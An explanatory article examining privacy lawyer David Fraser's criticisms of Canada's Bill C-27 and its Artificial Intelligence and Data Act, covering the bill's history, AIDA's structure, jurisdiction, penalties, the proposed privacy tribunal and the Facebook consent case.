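# David Fraser on Canada's Bill C-27 and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

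## Who David Fraser is and what Bill C-27 proposed

David Fraser is a Canadian privacy lawyer and a partner at McInnes Cooper in Halifax, Nova Scotia. He writes the Canadian Privacy Law Blog. Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a federal bill that would have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses and created the country's first statute on artificial intelligence in the private sector. It died in Parliament in January 2025. Fraser commented on the bill both before and after it died, most formally as a witness before a House of Commons committee on 24 October 2023.

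### Fraser's career and clients

Fraser earned his law degree at Dalhousie University in Halifax in 1999 and joined the Nova Scotia bar in 2001, the year Canada's current federal privacy law for businesses took effect. He has worked with that law throughout his career. The legal directory Chambers ranks him in its top band for privacy and data protection in Canada.

Fraser told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he had practised privacy law for 22 years and mostly advised international businesses on Canadian privacy rules (*Evidence*, 2023). He said most of these clients had already built a privacy program for Europe or California and wanted to make it work in Canada. He also advises Canadian businesses of all sizes and helps organizations under investigation by the federal Privacy Commissioner or the provincial commissioners. McInnes Cooper's profile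 of him lists Google as a regular client. Fraser represented the company before the Privacy Commissioner in several matters, including one about Street View cars that had collected data from Wi-Fi networks on Canadian streets.

Bill C-27 would therefore have regulated most of Fraser's clients. He told the committee that he was appearing in a personal capacity, but acknowledged that his experience with clients informed his opinions. According to the firm's profile, he has also worked for public bodies, and for both complainants and respondents in cases before the Commissioner.

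Outside the firm, Fraser teaches internet and media law, law and technology, and electronic commerce at Dalhousie's law school. He is a past president of the Canadian IT Law Association and a former chair of the privacy section of the Canadian Bar Association, the main professional body for Canadian lawyers. He was also known to parliamentary committees before Bill C-27. In September 2017, he answered MPs' questions on behalf of the bar association's privacy section, according to openparliament.ca (2017).

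He reaches a wider audience through his Canadian Privacy Law Blog and a YouTube channel. According to the Internet Society Canada Chapter, where he is a board member, the blog won a Canadian Law Blog Award in 2013 and the channel won one in 2023. The blog was still active in October 2026, with video and podcast versions alongside the written posts.

### The law that Bill C-27 would have replaced

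The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA, has governed privacy in the private sector at the federal level since 2001. It covers personal information that organizations collect, use or disclose in commercial activity, and the information of employees in federally regulated businesses such as banks and telecommunications companies. Unusually for a statute, it sets out its rules by attaching a model code from the Canadian Standards Association and requiring organizations to follow it, subject to exceptions. Consent is the usual basis for handling someone's information, and it is valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand what they are agreeing to. As Fraser explains in the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, acts mainly as an ombudsman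 who investigates complaints, issues findings and can publicly name the organization. The Commissioner's recommendations are not binding, so a complainant who wants an order or damages has to go to the Federal Court and prove the case there from the beginning.

Successive privacy commissioners and a Commons committee had asked for a stronger law for years. The government also had reason to act because of Canada's status under European privacy law. Since 2001, the European Commission has treated PIPEDA as adequate protection for European data, which lets companies send that data to Canada without extra contractual guarantees. By 2022, a new assessment was due under the EU's newer, stricter privacy regulation. The government first tried to reform the law with Bill C-11 in November 2020, but the bill died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. Bill C-27 carried over most of C-11, with changes,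 and added a part on artificial intelligence.

### Three statutes in one bill

The first and longest part of Bill C-27 was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, or CPPA. The Library of Parliament's guide for MPs, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), describes it as rewriting PIPEDA's principles in conventional legislative language, with several additions. Consent remained the default, but an organization would have had to explain more to obtain it, including the foreseeable consequences and the names or types of any third parties that might receive the information.

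Under new exceptions, a business could have collected or used personal information without consent for certain ordinary activities, such as providing a product the customer had asked for, or where it had a legitimate interest that outweighed any harm to the individual. Neither exception would have applied if the purpose was to influence the person's behaviour or decisions.

Bill C-27 would have given individuals the right to have their information deleted or anonymized, and the right to ask for an explanation when an automated decision system made a prediction, recommendation or decision that significantly affected them. The CPPA's definition of such a system covered any technology that assists or replaces human judgment, including a simple set of programmed rules.

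The larger change was in enforcement. PIPEDA's highest fine was $100,000. Under the CPPA, the Privacy Commissioner could have issued binding orders and recommended penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of an organization's gross global revenue, whichever was higher. For the most serious offences, a court could have imposed fines of up to $25 million or 5%, again whichever was higher. The second statute in the bill would have created the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal to hear appeals of the Commissioner's decisions and impose the penalties.

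The third statute was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA.

### AIDA as tabled in June 2022

AIDA had only 41 sections. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in a bulletin by the law firm AHBL, was broad. It covered any technology that, with full or partial autonomy, processes data about human activities using "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique" and produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The words "or another technique" left the list of methods open.

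The Act applied to people and companies that designed, developed, made available or managed AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade. Anyone who used anonymized data in this work had to have measures for how they anonymized and managed it, and anyone responsible for a system had to determine whether it was a "high-impact system". Most of the Act's other duties applied only to high-impact systems.

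Under the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a company selling software across Canada to rank job applicants would first have had to assess whether the software met the criteria for a high-impact system and record its reasoning. If it did, the company would have needed measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and would have had to monitor whether those measures worked. It would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the software on a public website, including its intended use, the kinds of recommendations it makes and the mitigation measures. If use of the software caused material harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.

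The scope of these duties depended on the definitions of "harm" and "biased output." "Harm" meant physical or psychological injury to an individual, or damage to that person's property or finances. It did not cover damage to a group or to society at large. "Biased output" meant content or a decision that, without justification, treated someone adversely on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. The definition excluded output meant to reduce a group's existing disadvantage.

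The company in the example would have run into trouble at the first step, because AIDA did not contain the criteria. It defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in regulations", and no regulations existed. One MP complained of the circularity in a Commons speech on the bill, which openparliament.ca reproduces, and asked when members would know what the bill meant. Lawyers call a statute of this type framework legislation: it sets out powers and general duties and leaves the detail to later rules. Charland and colleagues list a good deal more that AIDA left to the cabinet or the minister:

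- the meaning of "material harm", which triggered the duty to notify;
- the qualifications of auditors;
- the content of a company's records, and the time and manner of publication;
- the whole scheme of administrative penalties, including which breaches would attract one and how much it would cost.

"Serious harm", a phrase that appears in the Act's statement of purpose, had no definition and no promise of one.

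The Act would not have applied to federal institutions. It would also have exempted any product, service or activity directed or controlled by the defence minister or by the heads of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Cabinet could have extended the same exemption by regulation to other federal or provincial departments and agencies. In a later guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the department in charge of the bill, reasoned that government already answered to stricter human rights obligations under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and to a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions. It added that a private company selling a high-impact system to police, courts or health authorities would still have had to comply.

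A minister would have enforced the Act. The minister could have demanded a company's records, ordered an audit at the company's expense, required changes in response to the audit and, where there was a serious risk of imminent harm, ordered the company to stop using the system. The minister could also have designated a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and delegated any of these powers, except the power to make regulations. The Act did not require the minister to fill this post. Unlike the Privacy Commissioner, its holder would have worked for the minister and had no independent standing before Parliament.

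AIDA's offences came in two tiers. The lower tier covered breaches of the duties described above, along with obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor. The upper tier had three offences, which applied to all AI systems, high-impact or not. The first was possessing or using personal information for an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. The second was making a system available while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that, if the harm then occurred. The third was making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, if the loss then occurred. The maximum punishments depended on whether prosecutors chose the more serious procedure (indictment) or the simpler one (summary conviction).

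| | Organization, on indictment | Organization, on summary conviction | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue | Greater of $5 million and 2% | Fine at the court's discretion on indictment; up to $50,000 on summary conviction |
| Upper tier | Greater of $25 million and 5% of gross global revenue | Greater of $20 million and 4% | On indictment, a fine at the court's discretion, up to five years less a day in prison, or both; on summary conviction, up to $100,000, two years less a day, or both |

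Both tiers were criminal, so a company that failed to keep proper records could in principle have faced prosecution, although it would have had a defence if it could show due diligence.

### From tabling to prorogation

François-Philippe Champagne, then minister of innovation, science and industry, tabled Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The Parliament of Canada's record, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, lists six days of debate at second reading, the stage at which MPs decide whether to accept a bill in principle. They approved the bill on 24 April 2023 in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

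The committee opened its hearings on 26 September 2023, and Champagne told members that day that he was considering amendments. Two days later they passed a motion asking to see the drafts. He sent an overview on 3 October, and on 17 October the committee asked for the full text of the privacy amendments but agreed to wait for the AIDA ones. The AIDA amendments arrived on 28 November, the release date given in *Bill C-27* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken. When Fraser testified on 24 October, he and the other witnesses that day had AIDA's 2022 text and a summary of the planned changes, but not their wording.

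The changes were substantial. The main one put an initial list of high-impact uses into the Act itself, which cabinet could later alter by regulation. It had seven classes:

1. employment decisions, such as hiring and pay;
2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. the use of biometric information to identify people or assess their behaviour or state of mind;
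4. the moderation and ranking of content on search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, with an exception for medical devices, which other rules already covered;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them;
7. assistance to police in law enforcement.

Other amendments added duties for general-purpose systems such as chatbots and divided responsibilities between the developers and operators of AI systems. They also brought definitions closer to international ones and strengthened the role of the AI and Data Commissioner.

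Hearings ran into 2024, and the committee then moved to clause-by-clause study, in which members vote on each provision and amendment. The committee paused that work on 29 May 2024, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker, an online record of AI policy. Parliament lists 34 meetings on the bill, including three after the pause, the last on 26 September. In November the committee confirmed that the study would stay on hold until at least February 2025.

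It never resumed. Prorogation formally ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025 and killed every unfinished government bill, including Bill C-27. The bill was still in committee, so the full House never voted on the amendments and the Senate never received the text. PIPEDA remained in force. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) reports that on 15 June 2026 AI minister Evan Solomon introduced a new privacy bill, the government's third attempt to replace PIPEDA. The new bill has no counterpart to AIDA.

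## Fraser's objections to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Fraser paid AIDA little attention at first. In June 2022 he published an overview of Bill C-27 that covered the privacy statutes and left AIDA to "another episode". A week later, in *Preparing for Canada's new Consumer Privacy Protection Act* (2022), he wrote that he would not be surprised if Parliament passed the bill largely unchanged by the end of the year. He published nothing on AIDA on his blog between that post and *Where to find me* (2022), published on 18 December.

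His criticisms appear in three later statements. He made most of them in a few sentences at the end of his opening remarks to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 24 October 2023, after spending the bulk of his five minutes on privacy. That November he spoke to the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine* for its article *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI*. On 3 March 2025, two months after the bill died, McInnes Cooper published *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, by Fraser and his colleague Sarah Anderson Dykema, which draws five lessons for the next government that tries to regulate AI. Four repeat and expand points from his testimony, and the other, on the independence of the AI and Data Commissioner, is new.

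### A separate bill with its own study

Fraser told the committee that AIDA "should be its own bill and subject to its own study". He still held this view in June 2026, when he wrote on the Canadian Privacy Law Blog that the AI legislation "didn't belong in Bill C-27 in the first place".

The bill's history gives Fraser some support. The CPPA and the privacy tribunal had both appeared in Bill C-11 in 2020, so critics had already examined a first version. AIDA had no such predecessor, as HillNotes' *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (2025), a Library of Parliament publication, confirms. Fraser and Anderson Dykema write that AIDA's inclusion surprised many people and that many saw the lack of significant consultation with industry or civil society as a serious problem. Fasken, another business law firm, takes a similar view in *Prorogation's digital impact* (2025), writing that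 the lack of consultation and the heavy use of regulations pushed the government into trying to redesign the law while Parliament was still studying it.

In November 2022 the government agreed to let MPs vote on AIDA separately from the privacy statutes, largely because of complaints that AIDA was vague, according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. But after the votes of April 2023, all three statutes went to the same committee for the same hearings. This left little time for AI when Fraser appeared. Five witnesses shared the panel, and members spent most of their time on consent, children's data, anonymization and the tribunal. They asked Fraser one question about AIDA.

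The amendments made the problem worse. When the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced them in September 2023, he told committee members they would see the legal text at clause-by-clause study, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The committee would normally have finished hearing witnesses by then. Conservative MP Bernard Généreux objected that the changes would "essentially define the bill" and that members had no copy. The committee demanded details, and Champagne sent a 12-page letter. According to Tech Newsday's *Search engines, social media platforms to come under Canada's AI law* (2023), the letter still lacked exact wording in places.

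The full text of the AIDA amendments followed on 28 November, five weeks after Fraser testified. The 2022 text had left open whether the Act covered software that ranks job applicants. The amendments would have settled this by listing employment decisions as a high-impact use in the Act itself. They would also have divided duties between the company that built the software and the employer that used it.

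Fraser did not comment on the planned AIDA amendments at the hearing. The 2025 article criticizes one of them, the treatment of general-purpose AI, but its complaint about process concerns the lack of consultation before the bill. The government did consult afterwards. According to Gowling WLG, Champagne's October letter summarized some of the discussions that led to the amendments. This partly answers the charge that nobody asked industry or civil society, but the timing was still a problem because witnesses in September, October and most of November were commenting on a text that the government had already decided to replace.

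Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute told a bar association symposium that AIDA's definition of high-impact systems needed work before the bill passed, but that such problems should not stop it. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, replied that since the government expected to spend at least two years consulting on regulations after AIDA passed, it could use that time to consult on a better bill instead. Fraser's position was closer to Sookman's. He told National Magazine that it was too early for Canada to build its own model of AI legislation.

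### Leaving the detail to regulations

The best-known complaint about AIDA is that it was framework legislation with very little substance. Fraser made this complaint only in a qualified form. At the October hearing, Conservative MP Rick Perkins, in a question to Fraser, summed up the government's approach as "Trust us; we'll do it all in regulation." Fraser answered on federal jurisdiction and did not address the charge. Sookman made the complaint much more forcefully. He compared AIDA to "an algorithmic black box" and told the industry committee that it gave a minister so much power that it was "an affront to Parliament", as IT World Canada reported.

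Speaking for himself and not for the bar association, Fraser was more hesitant. He told National Magazine that one could "rationally take the position" that regulations would fix AIDA, because governments can change them faster than statutes. "But I'm afraid we're going to regret this", he added, because the Act had "structural issues". Regulations could not have fixed at least two of the faults he had described to the committee a few weeks earlier, because cabinet cannot use a regulation to remove an exemption that the statute grants or to expand the federal Parliament's powers.

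Fraser has since made a similar but more general remark about the 2026 privacy bill, writing on the Canadian Privacy Law Blog that "like so many recent bills, a huge amount is left to the regulations". This suggests some impatience with the practice, but it is much milder than Sookman's argument that AIDA insulted Parliament.

Daniel Therrien, the Privacy Commissioner from 2014 to 2022, defended the approach at the same hearing. He called AIDA "brief, even skeletal" and said he understood the concern, but he thought a short statute was defensible because the technology was young and changing quickly. He later warned members against regulating it "too precisely, too quickly". But he said that if the Act was going to be this imprecise, Parliament should at least write certain principles into it, starting with the protection of fundamental rights, including privacy, in the development and use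 of AI.

The seven classes in the November amendments partly addressed the critics' objections, because a company could have learned from the Act whether its product was covered. Cabinet would still have been able to change the list.

### The exemption for government

Fraser called it dangerous to leave the government out of the Act. "The government has guns," he told the committee, and it also decides who gets benefits and who may immigrate.

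Fraser and Anderson Dykema argue that AI legislation should cover every organization, public and private. They say a customer who dislikes how a bank uses AI can move to another bank, but a person who dislikes how the tax or immigration authorities use it has nowhere else to go. Police and immigration decisions can also be matters of life and death, which is seldom true of a system that a bank or grocery store installs. They add that Canadian privacy and human rights laws already apply to both businesses and governments, so an AI law that covered only one of them would be an exception.

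The department in charge of the bill answered that federal institutions already had obligations under the Charter and a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions. The directive is binding, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists it among the instruments that still govern federal AI use now that AIDA is gone. However, it is an internal rule that the government can rewrite without Parliament's approval, and a department that breaks it does not face anything like the fines AIDA would have imposed on a company. The Charter is much stronger, but a person usually has to go to court to enforce it after the harm has happened, whereas AIDA's duties were meant to catch problems in advance.

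The amendments made the exemption for federal institutions harder to defend. Two of the seven new high-impact classes cover work done by public authorities, namely decisions by courts and administrative bodies and assistance to police. The government was therefore treating these uses as among the riskiest in the country. *Federal government releases proposed amendments to Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a bulletin from the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, lists five areas of change, none of which concerns the exemption. A federal police force would have been exempt from AIDA when using a system, even though the company that sold it would have had to comply.

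This objection also had support well outside the business bar. In *The Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2024), the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC) urged the government to extend the Act to federal institutions, expressly including defence and security bodies. Fraser and Anderson Dykema's call to cover all organizations seems to include those bodies too, though they do not discuss how, for example, a public register of AI systems would work for an intelligence agency.

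### Federal and provincial jurisdiction

Fraser said in his opening remarks that AIDA was open to a constitutional challenge. Perkins took him to mean a challenge under the Charter, which protects individual rights, and asked him to expand. Fraser instead discussed the division of powers between Parliament and the provinces.

Fraser said that Parliament has "very little jurisdiction" over, for example, a computer science researcher at the University of Toronto. He also said that when a small company in Nova Scotia or British Columbia decides to implement an AI system, the matter is not within Parliament's competence at that scale. He expected "significant gaps" between what a federal AI law could cover and what the provinces already controlled.

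The 2022 text already seems to address both examples. AIDA's main duties applied only to activities in the course of international or interprovincial trade. A professor who publishes basic research is probably not engaged in trade, so those duties would probably not have applied. The Nova Scotia company's position is less clear. If it built a tool for its own use in Halifax, it might also have fallen outside the Act. If it bought the tool from a supplier in California, as many small companies would, the supplier would clearly have been trading across a border, and a court might have had to decide whether the buyer was too.

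Read this way, the examples show that AIDA would have left a good deal unregulated, not that it was invalid. Others noticed the same gaps. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, told the bar association symposium that the trade power was a limited basis for the Act. Her example was health care, which was on the minister's list of high-impact uses but which she considered purely provincial. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, had already said that the province would have to "fill in the gaps" because AIDA would not apply to its public sector, according to IAPP's *Ontario's IPC discussed effects of proposed federal AI regulation* (2022).

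By 2025 the claim had become stronger. Fraser and Anderson Dykema write that the federal government "simply doesn't have any jurisdiction" over a professor doing basic AI research, and that putting words about interprovincial trade into the Act "doesn't make it so". This is right in principle, because Canadian courts look at what a statute does, and a declaration of purpose cannot make a statute valid if it exceeds federal jurisdiction.

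They cite the Supreme Court's opinion on the Impact Assessment Act, released on 13 October 2023, eleven days before Fraser testified. That Act set up federal reviews of major projects such as mines and dams. A majority of the judges held that its central scheme was unconstitutional, partly because it let federal decision-makers weigh effects outside federal jurisdiction. The opinion is a fair warning against drafting too broadly, but it concerned environmental effects and did not decide anything about trade, AI or university research.

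A closer precedent is the Court's 2011 opinion on a proposed national securities regulator. Ottawa relied on Parliament's limited power to regulate trade that affects the country as a whole, even when that trade does not cross a border. The Court held that this power did not allow Parliament to take over the day-to-day regulation of the securities industry. A province could have made a similar argument against federal rules for AI in local hiring or hospitals.

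Ottawa could have answered Fraser's constitutional objection by pointing to PIPEDA, which already applies to how a small Nova Scotia business handles its customers' data, even when the data never leaves the province. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. Parliament also has exclusive power over criminal law, which allows it to prohibit dangerous conduct anywhere in Canada, and in 1997 the Court upheld federal controls on toxic substances under that power. AIDA's three most serious offences, such as recklessly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, look like ordinary criminal law and would have been the easiest parts to defend. Duties to keep records and publish descriptions would have been harder to defend. Fraser had good reason to call AIDA open to challenge, but it is much less certain that a challenge would have succeeded.

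Fraser and Anderson Dykema suggest that the federal and provincial governments create a matching scheme through a body like the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes for governments to adopt. Ottawa could then regulate cross-border trade in AI while the provinces covered hospitals, universities and local employers. This would deal with the gaps and the risk of a court challenge, but it would depend on every province passing its part. Fraser and Anderson Dykema do not say what should happen if some refuse.

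### Alignment with other countries

Many of Fraser's clients arrive with a foreign compliance program, which may explain why he wanted Canada to accept foreign compliance. He proposed to the committee that a company that followed a European law should not have to prove its compliance again in Canada if Canada had deemed that law "substantially similar" to its own.

Canadian privacy law already lets businesses follow a provincial statute in place of the federal one. Where the federal cabinet finds a province's privacy statute substantially similar to PIPEDA, businesses in that province generally follow the provincial law for what they do there. Fraser would have applied the same test to foreign AI laws. The 2025 article proposes mutual recognition, so that Canadian companies could enter the European market as easily as European ones could enter Canada. Ottawa could have recognized European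 law on its own, but recognition of Canadian law in Europe would have needed the agreement of the European Union, which had not yet finished its AI Act in October 2023.

Fraser saw that as a reason to wait. "We have to recognize that Canada is a very small market," he told National Magazine, and he thought it far-fetched that Canada could be "the tail that wags the dog". He wanted larger economies to go first, but they were going in different directions. Sookman argued that Canada should align mainly with the United States, its largest trading partner, which was then leaving AI risks to existing federal agencies. The 2025 article names the European Act as the example to be compatible with. Canada could not have matched both, though a company that sells in both markets would have gained something from either choice.

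Fraser and Anderson Dykema say that AIDA failed to achieve the harmony its supporters advertised. Their main example is that it deemed generative, general-purpose AI "automatically 'high-risk'", which they call radically out of step with the rest of the world. The example is wrong, because no provision of the 2022 text did this and none of the seven classes in the 2023 amendments was for general-purpose systems. Deeth Williams Wall lists the duties for those systems separately. Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* likewise describes high-impact and general-purpose systems as two categories that AIDA attempted to regulate.

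A more charitable reading is that the amended AIDA treated a chatbot as risky by default in the loose sense that its developer would have had legal duties because of what the chatbot was, before anyone used it to hire or diagnose people. But the European Act also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, so on this point the amendments brought Canada closer to the law that the article recommends. A better example would have been the moderation and ranking of content on search engines and social media, which the amended AIDA classed as high-impact and which has no equivalent in the European list of high-risk uses.

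### Research before release

Fraser's last request to the committee was to take research and development out of the bill, arguing that AI "presents no real risk of harm to an individual" until it reaches the public. Fraser and Anderson Dykema repeat the claim in 2025 and say that AIDA covered even the most basic research. They want the heavier duties, such as risk assessment and documentation, to begin when a company is about to deploy a product. They soften the earlier position slightly by saying that if a future law includes research at all, it should do so "with a light touch".

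AIDA covered development. In its *Bill C-27 summary*, the government promised rules for "responsible development and deployment", and designing a system was a regulated activity. But the article overstates how far this went. AIDA was limited to interprovincial and international trade, which would have excluded much of the university research that worried Fraser, and most of its duties applied only to high-impact systems. The duty to publish a description began when someone made a system available or managed its operation. The burden would have fallen mainly on companies developing commercial products in sensitive areas. Fraser had a reasonable point about these companies, because a team that is still deciding whether an idea works cannot say much about how it will affect its eventual users.

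The claim that there is no risk before release is harder to accept. A developer can harm people through the data it trains on, even if it never sells the result. AIDA would have addressed this by making it an offence to knowingly use personal information that came from a crime. A complete exemption for research would have removed that protection at the stage where it matters most. Tests can also affect outsiders. If a developer connects an unreleased system to the internet, for example, the system's mistakes could reach other people's computers.

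Neither example requires all of AIDA's duties to apply in a laboratory. They fit better with the "light touch" of 2025 than with the complete removal Fraser asked for in 2023. A narrower rule could exempt research from publication requirements and most paperwork, but keep the ban on stolen data and require precautions when a test connects a system to the outside world.

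## Fraser on regulators, penalties and automated decisions

Fraser's main concern about enforcement in Bill C-27 was who would decide whether a company had broken the law. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in October 2023 that there was an emerging consensus for giving the Privacy Commissioner the power to issue binding orders and penalties. He did not ask members to reject these powers, but said they required a matching increase in procedural fairness that the bill did not provide.

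### One office with several roles

Fraser saw a potential conflict in a Privacy Commissioner who acts as advocate, educator, police, judge and "executioner". The conflict matters less under PIPEDA, because the Commissioner's findings are not binding. Under the CPPA, the Commissioner could have argued publicly for a strict reading of a rule, investigated a company under that reading, found a violation and ordered the company to change its business.

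He compared the system he wanted to a traffic ticket. A driver can pay the ticket and move on, or dispute it, and then the police officer has to prove the facts to an impartial decision-maker. The Commissioner could recommend a penalty and act as prosecutor, but someone else would decide whether a violation had occurred and how large the penalty should be.

The privacy tribunal in Bill C-27 would have met only part of this demand. It would have set the penalty, but the Commissioner would already have decided that the company broke the law. On appeal, the tribunal could have corrected any legal error, but it could have overturned a finding of fact only for a clear and decisive mistake. A driver in traffic court has more protection, because the officer has to prove everything. Fraser later wrote on the Canadian Privacy Law Blog that the tribunal would have had to issue orders as well as penalties.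 However, Charland and colleagues list orders among the Commissioner's powers, so the Commissioner would have had more authority than Fraser described.

Fraser told the committee that the independent decision-maker could be either the tribunal or the Federal Court, but he leaned towards the court. A new tribunal would need years "to hire the staff, rent the photocopiers", he said, and this would delay the law. As a compromise, he suggested applying the extra safeguards only to penalties above a threshold, though he did not give a figure. This would let the Commissioner settle small cases quickly. But an order to delete a database or stop offering a service can cost a company more than a fine, and a threshold based only on penalties would not cover such orders.

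### The replies from Therrien and others

Daniel Therrien, the former Privacy Commissioner, opposed the tribunal at the same hearing. He said it would duplicate the expert work of the Commissioner's office and make people wait longer for a remedy. Quebec's regulator can issue orders and impose fines itself, so in a joint investigation the federal decision would take effect later than Quebec's. Therrien also argued that one agency can both investigate and judge. He said many Canadian agencies do so by keeping the two functions separate internally, and a court can review whether they treated a company fairly.

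Canadian law supports him on that point. In a 1989 case about Alberta's securities commission, the Supreme Court accepted that a legislature may give one body overlapping investigative and judicial roles. Fraser conceded that internal controls were a possible model, but thought the size of the penalties called for more. He also cited the Canadian examples of the competition commissioner, who brings cases to a separate Competition Tribunal, and human rights law, which has both a commission and a tribunal.

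Therrien was less accurate about foreign practice. He said that in every other system the privacy regulator could make these rulings at first instance. But Danish courts impose the fines for violations of European privacy law, and Australia's regulator has to ask a federal court for the largest penalties. Both systems are closer to Fraser's Federal Court option than to the bill's tribunal, and Therrien could fairly call that tribunal unusual.

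The business lawyers at the hearing disagreed about the tribunal. Adam Kardash, who appeared for the Canadian Anonymization Network, was "fully in favour" of it because penalties for larger companies could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Éloïse Gratton, a privacy lawyer at BLG, worried that it would add to businesses' risk under a law with many grey areas. She feared that it might damage companies' relationship with the Commissioner's office, which they can now consult informally about planned products.

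Bill C-36, the privacy bill of June 2026, contains a process similar to Fraser's ticket. A company that does not contest a notice of contravention is treated as having admitted the contravention, and the proposed order and penalty take effect. If it contests the notice, the case goes to a new digital commission that acts as a tribunal, with an appeal to the Federal Court. But the commissioner who issues the notice would belong to the same commission. Fraser wrote that this official would be "less independent and more beholden to the government" than the Privacy Commissioner, and that he was not convinced the change was a good idea.

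### A penalty based on worldwide revenue

Under the CPPA, the tribunal could have imposed a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. A retailer with $20 billion in worldwide revenue that misused its Canadian customers' location data could have faced a penalty of up to $600 million, even if it earned most of its money outside Canada. For a company with $4 million in revenue, the maximum would have been $10 million. In setting the amount, the tribunal would have had to consider the company's ability to pay.

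Fraser spoke of possible "multi-billion-dollar penalties". A 3% penalty reaches $2 billion only if a company's revenue is at least about $67 billion, so this concern applies to very few businesses. One is Alphabet, which owns Fraser's regular client Google and had more than US$300 billion in revenue in 2023.

He also worried that companies could be penalized twice for the same conduct. Federal and provincial commissioners increasingly investigate companies jointly, as they did with the Tim Hortons coffee chain, whose app had collected customers' location data. Quebec's privacy law allows administrative penalties of up to 2% of worldwide revenue. The retailer in the example could therefore have faced another $400 million from Quebec, for a combined maximum of $1 billion after one joint investigation.

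The overlap Fraser described was real because both penalty limits were based on the company's worldwide revenue. The two penalties would not necessarily have punished exactly the same wrong, since Quebec would have been acting for people in Quebec and the federal regulator for people across the country. An independent federal tribunal would not have removed the overlap, because Quebec could still have imposed its own penalty. A rule requiring each regulator to take the other's penalty into account would have addressed it more directly.

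The CPPA attached penalties only to certain violations. Therrien recommended extending them to all violations, starting with breaches of the rule that a company may use personal information only for appropriate purposes. He said recognizing privacy as a fundamental right would be "a pious wish" without sanctions.

### Private lawsuits

The CPPA would also have let people sue a company for loss or injury in the Federal Court or a provincial superior court, once a finding that the company had broken the law became final. Fraser asked the committee to allow these suits only in the Federal Court, if it kept the right to sue at all. He expected that a single incident would otherwise lead to duplicate cases across the country, in courts already short of judges and time.

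He returned to this in his June 2026 post because Bill C-36 offers the same choice of courts. His example was the Tim Hortons app, which had 1.6 million active users in July 2020. He wrote that each of them could in theory sue in a local court, and that even a small share doing so would overwhelm the system. He called it a possible "no harm, no foul" case, since regulators had found that the company did not use the location data.

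The example is weaker than it looks because, as Fraser notes, the actual dispute led to a few class actions and a settlement rather than many individual claims. The bill also limits damages to loss or injury a person has suffered, so a user who suffered none would have little reason to sue. His worry about parallel class actions in several provinces is more realistic.

Sending everything to the Federal Court could also create duplication. That court generally cannot hear claims between private parties under provincial law, and people who sue over a data breach often add claims for negligence or breach of contract. They would have to split their case between two courts or give up part of it.

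### The Facebook case

Fraser told the committee that the recent Facebook case was "a bit of a cautionary tale" and offered to say more, but no member asked. He mentioned the case right after arguing for an independent decision-maker, so he probably meant that a court had just rejected a finding the Commissioner had been confident about.

The case began with a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife", which launched on Facebook in 2013 and collected data about the people who installed it and their friends. Only 272 Canadians installed it, but Facebook estimates that the app may have received data about more than 600,000, according to CIPPIC (2026). Some of the data reached Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. In 2019 the Privacy Commissioner found that Facebook had failed to obtain meaningful consent and to safeguard its users' information. He then asked the Federal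 Court to enforce the finding.

Justice Michael Manson dismissed the case in April 2023, as Tech Newsday's *Federal court backs Facebook in fight with Canada’s privacy commissioner* (2023) reported. He held that the Commissioner had not produced enough evidence about what users understood or what Facebook could have done differently. He also held that Facebook's duty to safeguard the information ended once Facebook shared it with the app.

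This was the ruling Fraser knew when he testified, and it supported his argument. If the Commissioner had been able to act alone, Facebook might have faced a large penalty on evidence a judge considered inadequate.

On 9 September 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. It held that consent is judged objectively, by what a reasonable person would have understood, and that a court does not need testimony from individual users or experts. It found that Facebook had failed to obtain valid consent and to safeguard the data. Fraser said in National Magazine's *A strong signal to social media giants* that the ruling raised the standard for checking business partners. He said a company can still rely on a partner's good faith but will want to show that it had no reason to doubt it.

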